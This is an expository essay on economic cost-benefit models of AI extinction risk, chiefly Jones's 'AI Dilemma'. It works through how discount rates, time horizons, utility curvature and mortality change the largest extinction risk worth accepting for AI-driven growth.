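# Time Horizons and the Value of Survival in Cost-Benefit Models of AI Catastrophe

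## How these models add up the future

Cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe weigh the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence against the chance that it kills everyone. The benefits are usually faster growth in living standards, and sometimes longer lives as well. The result is usually the largest percentage risk of human extinction that would be worth accepting for those benefits. To calculate it, an economist has to estimate the value of the whole human future with and without the AI, which means deciding how many years to count and how much each is worth.

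The simplest model to start from is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He set out the trade-off in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) extended the analysis to a wider set of scenarios; "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends humanity. Economists have long used the welfare sums in these models to study saving and climate change, and the price of a life comes from research on what people pay for safety.

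### The decision

In Jones's version, consumption per person grows by 2% a year without the AI. With the AI, it grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme case, becomes infinite at once. Adopting the AI carries a one-time probability δ of killing every human, with no further danger if humanity survives. An imagined social planner, who cares about everyone's welfare, must either adopt the AI or reject it, and cannot wait for a safer version or fund safety research. Jones acknowledges both omissions and says that the calculation applies once further delay can no longer lower the risk. Growiec and Prettner pose a similar choice, with growth of 1.75% a year without the AI and between 5% and 40% with it.

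The planner compares only outcomes. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of how economists weigh the future, the philosopher Greaves notes that this approach sets aside whether people have rights that nobody may violate, even for a better overall outcome.

### The welfare sum

Each of the two futures gets a total:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = H

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Average consumption per person in year t is c(t). The function u converts it into flow utility, the welfare a person gets from a year of life, with death set at zero. N(t) is the number of people alive. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight, where ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At a ρ of 1%, a year of life a century from now has 37% of the weight of a year of life today. The integral adds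 up the discounted welfare from now until H, the evaluation horizon, which is the last date the model counts. Jones sets H to infinity.

Greaves calls this form "discounted-utilitarian" and acknowledges what it leaves out. It gives a unit of welfare the same weight whether it goes to someone miserable or someone already well off, and the standard version assumes that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount. It also adds up welfare moment by moment, whereas many philosophers would rather evaluate whole lives.

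Births and deaths fold into the discount rate. If people are born at a yearly rate b and die at a yearly rate m, the population in year t is N₀ · e^((b−m)t), where N₀ is its size today. Multiply that by e^(−ρt) and the two exponentials merge into e^(−rt), with

r = ρ + m − b

This r is the effective discount rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so his r is 2%.

An extinction risk that recurs every year also enters r. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, leave out pure time preference and derive the discount rate from mortality alone. Let M be the hazard rate, the chance per year that humanity goes extinct given that it has not done so yet. A selfish person is still alive after t years with probability (1−m)^t · (1−M)^t, and so discounts at roughly m + M. It makes no difference to such a person whether everyone else dies too. For a family line, or for a planner who adds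 up everybody's welfare, the rate is about m + M − b, because births make up for deaths. Births cannot make up for an extinction, so M stays in the rate whatever the birth rate is. With births and deaths both at 1% a year and a hazard rate of 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at 1.1% and the planner at 0.1% (own calculation). A planner who cares about average welfare, not population size, discounts at M alone. The one-off risk δ stays outside r because it does not recur each year.

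### The risk cutoff

Write W₀ for total welfare without the AI and W₁ for total welfare with it, if all goes well. After an extinction there is nobody left to have any welfare, so that branch is worth zero. Adopting the AI then yields (1 − δ) · W₁ + δ · 0 in expectation, and it beats doing without when (1 − δ) · W₁ is larger than W₀. The two options tie at

δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁

The risk cutoff is the largest one-off extinction risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare. It depends only on the ratio between the future's total value with successful AI and its total value without it. If successful AI makes the future worth 1% more, the cutoff is just under 1%. If it makes the future worth 25% more, the cutoff is 20%, and if it doubles the future's value, the cutoff is 50% (own calculations). The size of today's population multiplies both totals, so it doesn't affect the cutoff.

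### How much more consumption is worth

The cutoff therefore depends on how far extra consumption can raise flow utility. Jones uses a form that is standard in economics, constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The curvature parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. This kind of utility function is called "constant relative risk aversion" because someone who has it feels the same about risking a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor.

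The constant ū is there to make life better than death. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption. Death is set at zero, so without ū a planner would prefer extinction to any life. Jones sets the size of ū using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay per death avoided, inferred from their choices about small risks. For an American aged 40 with perhaps 40 years to live, that is around $10 million, or $250,000 for each year of life. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the same $10 million implies a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

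Set today's consumption at 1, and the factor of six fixes ū at 6 for γ = 1, at 7 for γ = 2 and at 6.5 for γ = 3. Flow utility then rises with consumption as follows (own calculations from Jones's calibration):

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.000 | 6.000 | 6.000 |
| 2 | 6.693 | 6.500 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.303 | 6.900 | 6.495 |
| 1,000 | 12.908 | 6.999 | 6.500 |
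| Infinite | Infinite | 7.000 | 6.500 |

When γ is above 1, the negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so flow utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. At γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption brings nine-tenths of the maximum possible gain in utility, and infinite consumption raises the utility of a year of life by only a sixth. If consumption would never grow without the AI, and the AI would make it infinite tomorrow, the cutoff risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 14% (own calculation). With γ at 1 or below, utility has no upper bound, and the same jump to infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1.

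Growiec and Prettner also prefer values above 1, based on estimates of how individuals behave. They caution that the parameter describes how willing a person is to shift consumption between years, and that it is not obvious the same number should determine how much existential risk humanity accepts. This caution applies to all these models.

The constant in the utility function deserves as much suspicion as the curvature. Growiec and Prettner set it so that flow utility is zero at a subsistence level of consumption, rather than deriving it from the value of a statistical life. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level (own calculation). At γ = 2, this puts today's flow utility at 99.998% of its ceiling, compared with 86% in Jones's calibration, and makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six.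 In their model, AI can therefore raise flow utility very little. Much of the gap between the two papers' cutoffs at γ = 2 comes from this constant rather than from how many years they count.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

The rate r applies to welfare. The discount rates that governments publish mostly apply to money, and they are higher because they include a second reason to give the future less weight: people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The Ramsey equation, which Greaves explains at length, combines the two reasons. In the notation used here, the rate on money is ρ + γg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. Greaves reports that the Stern Review of climate change (2007) used a pure time preference of 0.1% and a money rate of 1.4%, while the economist William Nordhaus used 1% and 5%.

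Until recently, British practice used both kinds of rate. HM Treasury's official guidance, *Discounting* (February 2026), prescribed 3.5% for ordinary costs and benefits over the first 30 years and 1.5% for effects on health and life. The health rate was lower because an additional year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, then advised the Treasury to convert health into money first and discount nearly everything at 3%, and the University of York (2026) reported that the government had lowered its headline rate to that level. Freeman and Groom objected that a separate health rate complicates the guidance, but they describe it as "not strictly incorrect" and calculate that the two methods give practically the same answer if the money value of health rises by 2% a year.

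In the AI models, the utility function u already accounts for the falling value of extra consumption, so discounting the welfare sum at a money rate of 3.5% would count that effect twice. A year of life a century from now would then get 3% of the weight of a year today, compared with 22% at a rate of 1.5% (own calculation).

### What a stream of welfare adds up to

With bounded utility, flow utility moves within a narrow band, between 6 and 7 in the example above. A steady stream of one unit a year is thus a fair first approximation to the future, and its total has a simple formula. The integral of e^(−rt) is −e^(−rt)/r. Take its value at H, subtract its value at 0, and the result is

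A(r, H) = (1 − e^(−rH))/r

As H grows without limit, e^(−rH) vanishes and the total becomes 1/r. As r falls to zero, the total becomes H, a plain count of years. Some values (own calculations):

| Effective discount rate | H = 100 years | H = 1,000 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 63.2 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 95.2 | 632.1 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | No finite total |

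If each year is worth 1, a hundred undiscounted years are worth 100, and so is an infinite future discounted at 1% a year. But the two methods weight individual years very differently. A cut-off after a century gives year 99 full weight and year 101 none, while a 1% discount rate gives each of those years a little over a third of full weight.

Over a 100-year horizon, the discount rate r matters less than economists' decades of debate about it would suggest. Cutting r from 3% to 0.1% multiplies the discounted total by 3, from 31.7 to 95.2. With r at 0.1%, extending the horizon from 100 years to infinity multiplies the total by 10.5, from 95.2 to 1,000. At 3%, the same extension adds only 5%. The share of an infinite future's discounted value that falls after horizon H is e^(−rH), so it depends on the product of the rate and the horizon. A 100-year horizon leaves out 5% of the infinite total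 at a rate of 3%, 37% at 1% and 90% at 0.1%.

Growth in consumption needs only one more term. For γ above 1, with today's consumption at 1 and growth at a steady rate g, welfare per head of today's population is

ū · A(r, H) − A(r + (γ−1)g, H)/(γ−1)

The first part is what people would have if they lived at the ceiling from the start. The second is their shortfall from that ceiling, which closes sooner with faster growth. With γ = 2, r = 2% and no end date, the total is 325 at 2% growth and 341.7 at 10%. This gives a cutoff of 4.9%, the figure Jones reports.

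### Where the modeller has to choose

Data can roughly inform γ, g and the value of a statistical life, but they help much less with the horizon H. Truncation means ending the sum at a finite date and giving later years no value. A modeller who finds that too harsh can add a terminal value at H, a single number that stands for everything afterwards. The continuation value is the total value of the future that follows if civilization survives. There is little evidence on what survival is worth a century or ten centuries from now, since the formulas extend today's constant ū, along with assumed paths for population and consumption, to people about whom nobody knows anything. The zero that multiplies δ is appropriate for a catastrophe that kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. But existential risk, as Growiec and Prettner define it, also covers futures in which humans live on in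 a permanently and drastically worse condition, and for those the modeller has to replace the zero with some other number.

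## When the length of the future cancels out

In the simpler of the two models in Jones's 2024 paper, the length of the future has no effect on the answer. The planner decides how long to run the AI before switching it off forever, rather than having to either adopt it permanently or reject it.

### The set-up

Consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI is in use, so after T years it rises from c₀ to c = c₀ · e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a risk h of killing everyone, so humanity survives all T years with probability e^(−hT). Jones writes this yearly risk as δ, but we use h to distinguish it from the one-off risk. If the yearly risk is 1%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years of use.

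Jones then takes time out of the problem. All the growth and all the risk from those T years arrive at the moment of decision. If humanity survives, N people consume the constant amount c forever, with no more growth and no more danger. T is therefore a measure of how intensively humanity uses the AI, although it is easier to think of it in years. Every future year is now like every other, so the welfare sum reduces to population times flow utility divided by the discount rate, and expected welfare is

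EW = e^(−hT) · N · u(c) / r

### When to switch it off

Running the AI for one more year has a cost and a benefit. The cost is a probability h of losing the whole future, which is worth N · u(c)/r. The benefit is that everyone's consumption rises by g · c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. That gain also lasts forever, so it is multiplied by N/r as well. At the best stopping point, the two are equal:

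h · u(c) · N/r = g · c · u′(c) · N/r

N/r appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/h

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer if the curvature γ is 1 or more. The planner switches the AI off when v(c) reaches the ratio of growth to risk. Jones presented the model in May 2023 at a Princeton lecture series, and Markus' Academy (2023) notes in its summary that neither population size nor the discount rate affects the solution.

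With AI growth of 10% a year, Jones gets these results:

| Curvature γ | Yearly risk | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 1%, g/h is 10, so the AI runs until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility (γ = 1), v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. For comparison, Jones notes that US output per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level.

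At a yearly risk of 2%, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even the first year of use isn't worth the danger. Under log utility, the planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly risk is 1%, but accepts no chance of it when the yearly risk is 2%.

Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

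The planner stops using the AI before reaching the highest risk they would tolerate. Under log utility with a 1% yearly risk, they stop at 40 years because the added risk of each further year outweighs its benefit. Any period of use up to about 95 years would still be better than never using the AI, although 95 years would carry a 61% chance of extinction (own calculation).

### Whose value of life

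The acceptable risk under this rule depends heavily on how the value of life changes with income. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, someone living on half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption. That person would run the AI for about five years even at a yearly risk of 2%, accepting a total risk of 10% (own calculation).

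The evidence on curvature is less settled than it might appear from the table. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post that reworks the paper, puts measured curvature at around 1.5. In the simple model, with a 1% yearly risk, that would mean eight years of use and a total risk of 8% (own calculation).

Lashkari, a New York Fed economist, arrives at a much lower curvature in the conference slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023, a date the slides carry by mistake). Lashkari starts from studies in which a 1% rise in income goes with a 0.5% to 1% rise in the value of a statistical life. In Jones's framework, this implies a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, would then fall as people got richer, and at a 1% yearly risk the planner would never switch the AI off,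 however likely extinction became (own calculation). That advice is hard to accept, but Lashkari's estimate shows that the data on the value of life don't simply imply a curvature of 2.

### Why a longer future changes nothing

The cancellation also holds for a finite horizon. If the planner ignores everything after a date H, the factor 1/r becomes A(r, H), the discounted number of years up to H. This factor multiplies both the cost and the benefit of another year of use, so it cancels too.

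This example assumes log utility and a 1% yearly risk. Without the AI, flow utility is 6 a year. After 40 years' worth of use it is 10, with a 67% chance that anyone is alive, or 6.7 a year in expectation. Over an undiscounted century, welfare per person totals 670 units with the AI and 600 without it. The totals are 6,703 and 6,000 over an undiscounted millennium, and 670 and 600 over an infinite future discounted at 1% a year (own calculations). Using the AI is 12% better in each case, and 40 years remains the best length of use. The same is true for every finite horizon. With no discounting and no end date, both totals are infinite and their ratio is undefined.

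In the simple model, making the future a thousand times longer increases the loss from extinction, but it also makes the benefit of AI last a thousand times longer. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that Jones ignores the vast future that would go unused after an extinction and therefore overvalues options that risk it. But the size of the future is a reason for caution only if some of that future would have gone well without the AI's help. That is reasonable to believe, but the simple model rules it out, because consumption never grows again once the AI is off.

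### What the cancellation requires

The horizon also cancels out when the planner faces a single decision with a one-off risk. If AI immediately and permanently raises flow utility from u₀ to u₁, the risk cutoff is 1 − u₀/u₁. For a tenfold rise in consumption with γ = 2, the cutoff is 13%.

This result relies on four conditions: constant flows of welfare, an immediate gain, the same discount rate with and without the AI, and nothing of value left after extinction. Without them, the horizon matters (own calculations, with no discounting except where stated):

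- If consumption would have grown without the AI, the AI adds proportionally less to later years, so a longer horizon lowers the cutoff.
- If the tenfold rise takes 50 years to arrive, a longer horizon raises the cutoff, from 7% over a century to 12.5% over a millennium.
- If the AI's only benefit is to halve a death rate of 1%, so that the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, a longer horizon raises the cutoff, from 17% over a century to 25% over an infinite future.
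- If people enjoy 20 good years before the AI kills them, the cutoff is higher than 13%, but a longer horizon lowers it, from 16% over a century to 13.3% over a millennium.

The discount rates can also differ in the opposite direction. Growiec and Prettner allow for extinction long after an AI takeover, from a danger that builds up unnoticed. Such a continuing hazard raises the effective discount rate on the AI branch, so a longer horizon lowers the cutoff.

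Even a small difference between the two rates can outweigh every other factor. harsimony lets a successful AI raise population growth, which lowers the discount rate on that branch. The tolerable risk then rises linearly with the population growth rate and eventually passes 100%. The formula gives this impossible figure because it stops applying once the population growth rate exceeds the rate of pure time preference, at which point the welfare sum has no finite total.

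Population growth doesn't always make the length of the future matter again, though. In Houlden (2024), *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the population grows at a rate n only while the AI is running. This growth offsets the risk, so the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(h − n). With a yearly risk of 2% and population growth of 1%, the planner behaves as if the risk were 1%, and with log utility the best length of use goes from zero back to 40 years (own calculation). The population stays at its new size after the AI is switched off, so every later year has the same number of extra people and the length of the future still cancels.

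### Growth without the AI

In Jones's simple model, the planner chooses between AI-driven growth and no growth. Houlden changes this by letting consumption grow by 2% a year after the AI is switched off. In Houlden's version, the growth and risk from AI also build up over the years of use instead of arriving at once.

With AI growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and a curvature just above 1, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another of Houlden's cases, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The effect is smaller when AI growth is very fast, because growth of 2% a year is then a poor substitute.

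Suppose growth and risk build up year by year, but there is still no growth after the switch-off. At any date, one more year of use raises consumption in all the remaining years and puts those same years at risk. The number of remaining years cancels out, and the rule is still v(c) = g/h (own derivation). Spreading the risk over time therefore isn't what shortens the period of use. For this rule to hold, it is enough that growth and risk arrive together, even if they don't arrive immediately.

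Growth without the AI, at a rate g₀, does change the rule. For log utility and an infinite future, it becomes (own derivation)

ū + log c + g₀/r = (g − g₀)/h

The right side now counts only the growth the AI adds to the ordinary rate, which in this example is 8 percentage points instead of 10. The left side has a new term for the growth that survivors will enjoy anyway. This term makes extinction a greater loss, and because it contains r, the discount rate matters again. With a yearly risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI for 16 years at a discount rate of 5% and for 10 years at a rate of 2%. At a discount rate of 1% or below, the planner never turns it on.

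Without discounting, a finite horizon has a similar effect. If only the next century counts, the best length of use is 11 years, but if the next two centuries or more count, it is zero (own calculations). A planner who looks further ahead counts more years in which people would be well off without taking the gamble.

### Time to make it safer

Houlden also lets the planner wait for a safer AI, starting with a six-month pause before deployment. Consumption grows by 2% a year during the pause and by 30% a year once the AI is deployed. The yearly risk after deployment is then 0.95% or 0.9% instead of 1%.

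The planner always runs the AI for longer after the pause, because each year of use is less dangerous. But the pause raises total welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case, it increases the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When these conditions aren't met, delaying faster growth by six months reduces welfare more than the added safety increases it. Discounting affects this choice because the loss from the pause is immediate, while the gain from a better chance of survival is spread over the whole future.

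Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. The post originally reported that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that the original code had found local optima rather than the best solutions overall, and that new code finds some pause optimal in more cases. The post still includes the original table, whose pause lengths are unreliable because of this error. Houlden also acknowledges that a pause would reduce the risk only if it came with investment in safety research.

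## How a cut-off date changes the tolerable risk

In the second model of Jones's paper, consumption grows whether or not the planner adopts the AI, so the length of the future no longer cancels out. Jones counts every future year and gives no figures for a shorter horizon, but his formulas are simple enough to recalculate with an end date.

### Jones's dynamic model

The planner again has to either reject the AI or adopt it permanently at a one-off risk of extinction. Rejecting it means 2% growth, while adopting it brings either 10% growth or infinite consumption from the day of adoption, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He includes this case because an AI that could speed up growth that much could probably also help cure cancer and heart disease. The lower death rate would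 reduce the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%.

Jones gets these risk cutoffs:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The curvature of utility affects the cutoff far more than the speed of growth does. At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. In an interview republished by SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, Jones said that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". In the model it is about two-thirds as good, adding 16.7 units of discounted welfare per person compared with 25 for the singularity (own calculation).

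For a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff has a short formula. With today's value of life at six years of consumption, it is

δ* = 1/(1 + 6(γ−1)) × r/(r + (γ−1)g₀)

where g₀ is growth without the AI. The first fraction is the distance between today's flow utility and its ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. At γ = 2 that is one-seventh, because flow utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The second fraction accounts for ordinary growth, which closes the same gap more slowly. At a discount rate of 2% it equals one-half, and a half of one-seventh is 7.1%.

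The AI's benefit in this case is therefore temporary. The AI immediately gives people what they would otherwise have approached over a century or two, but extinction takes away every year that the model counts.

### Adding an end date

Suppose the planner truncates the sum at a horizon H. With the singularity, γ = 2 and no change in mortality, flow utility is 7 from the first day. Without the AI it is 7 − e^(−0.02t), which starts at 6, reaches 6.86 after a century and 6.98 after two. The gap between the two paths halves every 35 years. Writing A(r, H) for the discounted number of years up to H, as before, the cutoff becomes

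δ*(r, H) = A(r + 0.02, H) / (7 · A(r, H))

At a discount rate of 1% and a horizon of 100 years, for example, the calculation goes like this:

- A century contains A(0.01, 100) = (1 − e^(−1))/0.01 = 63.21 discounted years. At 7 units each, the future with AI is worth 442.5.
- The shortfall without AI is A(0.03, 100) = (1 − e^(−3))/0.03 = 31.67, so that future is worth 410.8.
- The cutoff is 1 − 410.8/442.5, or 7.2%.

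The same steps give the rest of the grid (own calculations; the 7.1% with no end date at a rate of 2% is Jones's published figure):

| Effective discount rate | H = 100 years | H = 1,000 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0 |

Over a century, the discount rate hardly matters. Lowering it from 2% to zero reduces the tolerable risk only from 8.1% to 6.2%. Extending the horizon from a century to a millennium divides the tolerable risk by almost six at a discount rate of 0.1%, but lowers it by only one percentage point at 2%, because discounting at 2% makes the later years nearly worthless.

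The highest tolerable risk is one-seventh of the average gap in living standards between people with AI and people without it. The average is expressed as a fraction of today's gap, with each year weighted by its discount factor. Over a century without discounting, the average gap is 43% of today's. A 2% discount rate raises it to 57% by giving more weight to the early decades, when the gap is still wide. Over a millennium without discounting, it is only 5%, because people without AI would live almost as well as people with it for at least eight of the ten centuries.

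Jones highlights the bottom right of the grid, though he gets there by lowering the discount rate. As the effective rate falls to zero, so does the highest one-off risk worth taking, even for infinite consumption. He links this to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for giving great weight to later generations. But the result also requires having no end date. A planner who weights every year equally but stops counting after a century will still accept a 6% chance of extinction, more than a planner with a 1% discount rate and no end date would accept.

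A time horizon can thus have the same effect as a discount rate without anyone having to defend a rate. In this model, counting only the next 100 years, undiscounted, gives the same tolerable risk as counting an endless future discounted at 1.5% a year. For a 1,000-year horizon, the equivalent discount rate is about 0.1% a year (own calculations).

### The break-even horizon

For any given risk, it is possible to find the horizon at which the gamble stops being worthwhile. Without discounting, the AI's benefit up to year H is the sum of the gaps, 50 · (1 − e^(−0.02H)). The expected loss is the risk δ times everything the survivors would have had, or δ · 7H. The two are equal when

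δ · 7H = 50 · (1 − e^(−0.02H))

For a 1% risk, the exponential term is negligible by the time the two sides are equal, which leaves H = 50/0.07, or about 714 years. The planner should adopt the AI if the cut-off is earlier than that, but not if it is later.

The benefit of an instant singularity can never exceed 50 units, however long the future is. A year of life at the best attainable standard is worth 7 units, so an instant singularity is worth about seven extra years at that standard for everyone in a population of constant size. A 1% chance of losing 714 such years is an expected loss of the same size. Each further year counted adds 7 units times the risk to the expected loss but does not increase the benefit.

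The larger the risk, the shorter the horizon must be to justify taking it. The break-even horizon is about 7,100 years for a 0.1% risk, 357 years for 2%, 133 years for 5% and 38 years for 10%. A risk above one-seventh, or 14.3%, isn't worth taking at any horizon (own calculations).

The break-even horizon is also very sensitive to curvature, as the undiscounted singularity case shows (own calculations):

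| Curvature γ | Cutoff, H = 100 years | Cutoff, H = 1,000 years | Break-even horizon for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 85.5% | About 472,000 years |
| 1.5 | 15.8% | 2.5% | 2,500 years |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 714 years |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 192 years |

Utility is bounded at γ = 1.01, but the ceiling is almost 18 times today's level and ordinary growth approaches it extremely slowly. A planner with that utility function would still be gaining from the singularity many thousands of years later, so a thousand-year horizon barely limits the risk they would accept. At γ = 3, people are already so close to the ceiling that two centuries of survival outweigh infinite wealth at a 1% risk.

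The break-even horizon also depends on growth. If consumption without the AI would rise by only 1% a year, the gap would take twice as long to close, and the horizon at γ = 2 would double to about 1,430 years. If growth without the AI stayed at its original rate but the AI produced 10% growth instead of a singularity, the horizon would fall to about 573 years (own calculations).

With discounting, there may be no break-even horizon. At any effective rate above about 0.15%, a 1% risk is worth taking for the singularity whether the planner's horizon is a century or infinite. At 0.1%, the planner accepts it only if the horizon is shorter than about 1,140 years (own calculations). So the choice between a long and an infinite horizon makes no difference to a risk of this size for someone who discounts at 1% or 2%, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks welfare should count equally whenever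 it occurs.

All these figures assume that ordinary growth eventually delivers nearly everything AI could. Houlden reports that the economist Philip Trammell doubts this. Even limitless wealth a thousand years ago could not buy medicines and devices that nobody had invented, so the ceiling on utility may rise as new products appear. If AI brought products that people would never have had without it, part of its benefit would be permanent. If it raised the ceiling by just 2% for all time, the undiscounted cutoff would level off near 2% instead of falling to zero, and a 1% risk would be worth taking at every horizon (own calculation). That would reverse the advice, even though nobody can measure so small a difference in the living standards of people a thousand years from now.

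### When AI also halves mortality

Longer lives raise the tolerable risk more than infinite wealth does. In Jones's main results, halving mortality raises the tolerable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29% with fast growth, and from 7.1% to 30.4% with a singularity. He explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year's flow utility. Most of the increase comes from the lower discount rate, which would justify a 25% risk even with no gain in consumption.

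Jones then gives the future more weight by lowering ρ − b, pure time preference minus the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%. The effective discount rate becomes 0.55% with today's mortality and 0.05% with half of it. For a singularity, the cutoffs become:

| Curvature γ | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, greater concern for future generations cuts the tolerable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, but triples it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI also brings longer lives.

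That conclusion depends heavily on the end date. Over a century, the future with AI is worth 682.8 units per person and the future without it 502.3, so the highest tolerable risk of extinction is about 26%. Over a millennium, the totals are 5,508.6 and 1,228.3, and the tolerable risk is about 78%. It reaches Jones's 91% only with no end date (own calculations). A longer horizon therefore favours the gamble, which is the opposite of the pattern for wealth alone. A planner facing a 50% risk of extinction should refuse if the model's horizon is shorter than about 308 years and accept if it is longer.

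The reason is that Jones holds the birth rate per head constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. The world with AI has 1.6 times as many people as the world without it after a century, and 148 times as many after a millennium. The consumption gain fades within a couple of centuries, but the population gain compounds, so each extra century counted adds a larger proportional advantage than the last. The singularity itself contributes almost nothing to the 91% cutoff, since the lower death rate alone would produce a cutoff of 90.9% if consumption were constant in both worlds (own calculations).

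The −0.45% is consistent with very different futures, depending on how it is split between time preference and births. If the planner has no pure time preference, the birth rate is 0.45%, which is below the death rate. Today's population of around 8 billion would then fall to about 33 million in a thousand years without AI, but only to about 5 billion with it. If pure time preference is 0.55% and the birth rate is 1%, the population stays at 8 billion without AI and grows to about 1.2 trillion with it. Jones's formula gives the same cutoff in both cases, because lower time preference and higher births have the same effect on the discount rate (own calculations). A reader might well find a 91% gamble easier to contemplate in one of these futures than in the other.

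The 91% cutoff also depends on Jones's choice of −0.45%, which he made to keep the total finite, because at −0.5% the effective rate with AI reaches zero. At −0.4%, the cutoff would have been 84%, and at −0.49% it would have been 98% (own calculations). At his chosen rate, 61% of the value of the future with AI lies more than a thousand years away, compared with 0.4% of the value of the future without it. The case for accepting such a high risk therefore depends mainly on people who would live after the year 3000, and on the assumption that a half-point difference in population growth lasts until then.

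### With a fixed number of births

Jones anticipates the objection that permanent population growth is driving the result, and checks it with another example. The same number of people, N, are born every year, and each lives for a fixed number of years, LE, with constant flow utility u(c). The population eventually settles at N · LE, so with no discounting, expected welfare per year is

W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

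Doubling life expectancy doubles the population and therefore doubles W. A planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

From this, Jones concludes that the constant birth rate is not important. The check supports his claim that someone who cares about the distant future might take a large risk for longer lives. But 50% is far below 91%, and the cutoff now cannot exceed 50% however long the horizon. The example also compares two settled populations and ignores the transition between them. If everyone's lifespan rises from 100 to 200 years at the moment of adoption, nobody dies of old age for a century and the population grows steadily until it has doubled. The cutoff is 33% if we count only that century and 49% if we count the first millennium (own calculations). The horizon still matters, but much less than when the population grows forever.

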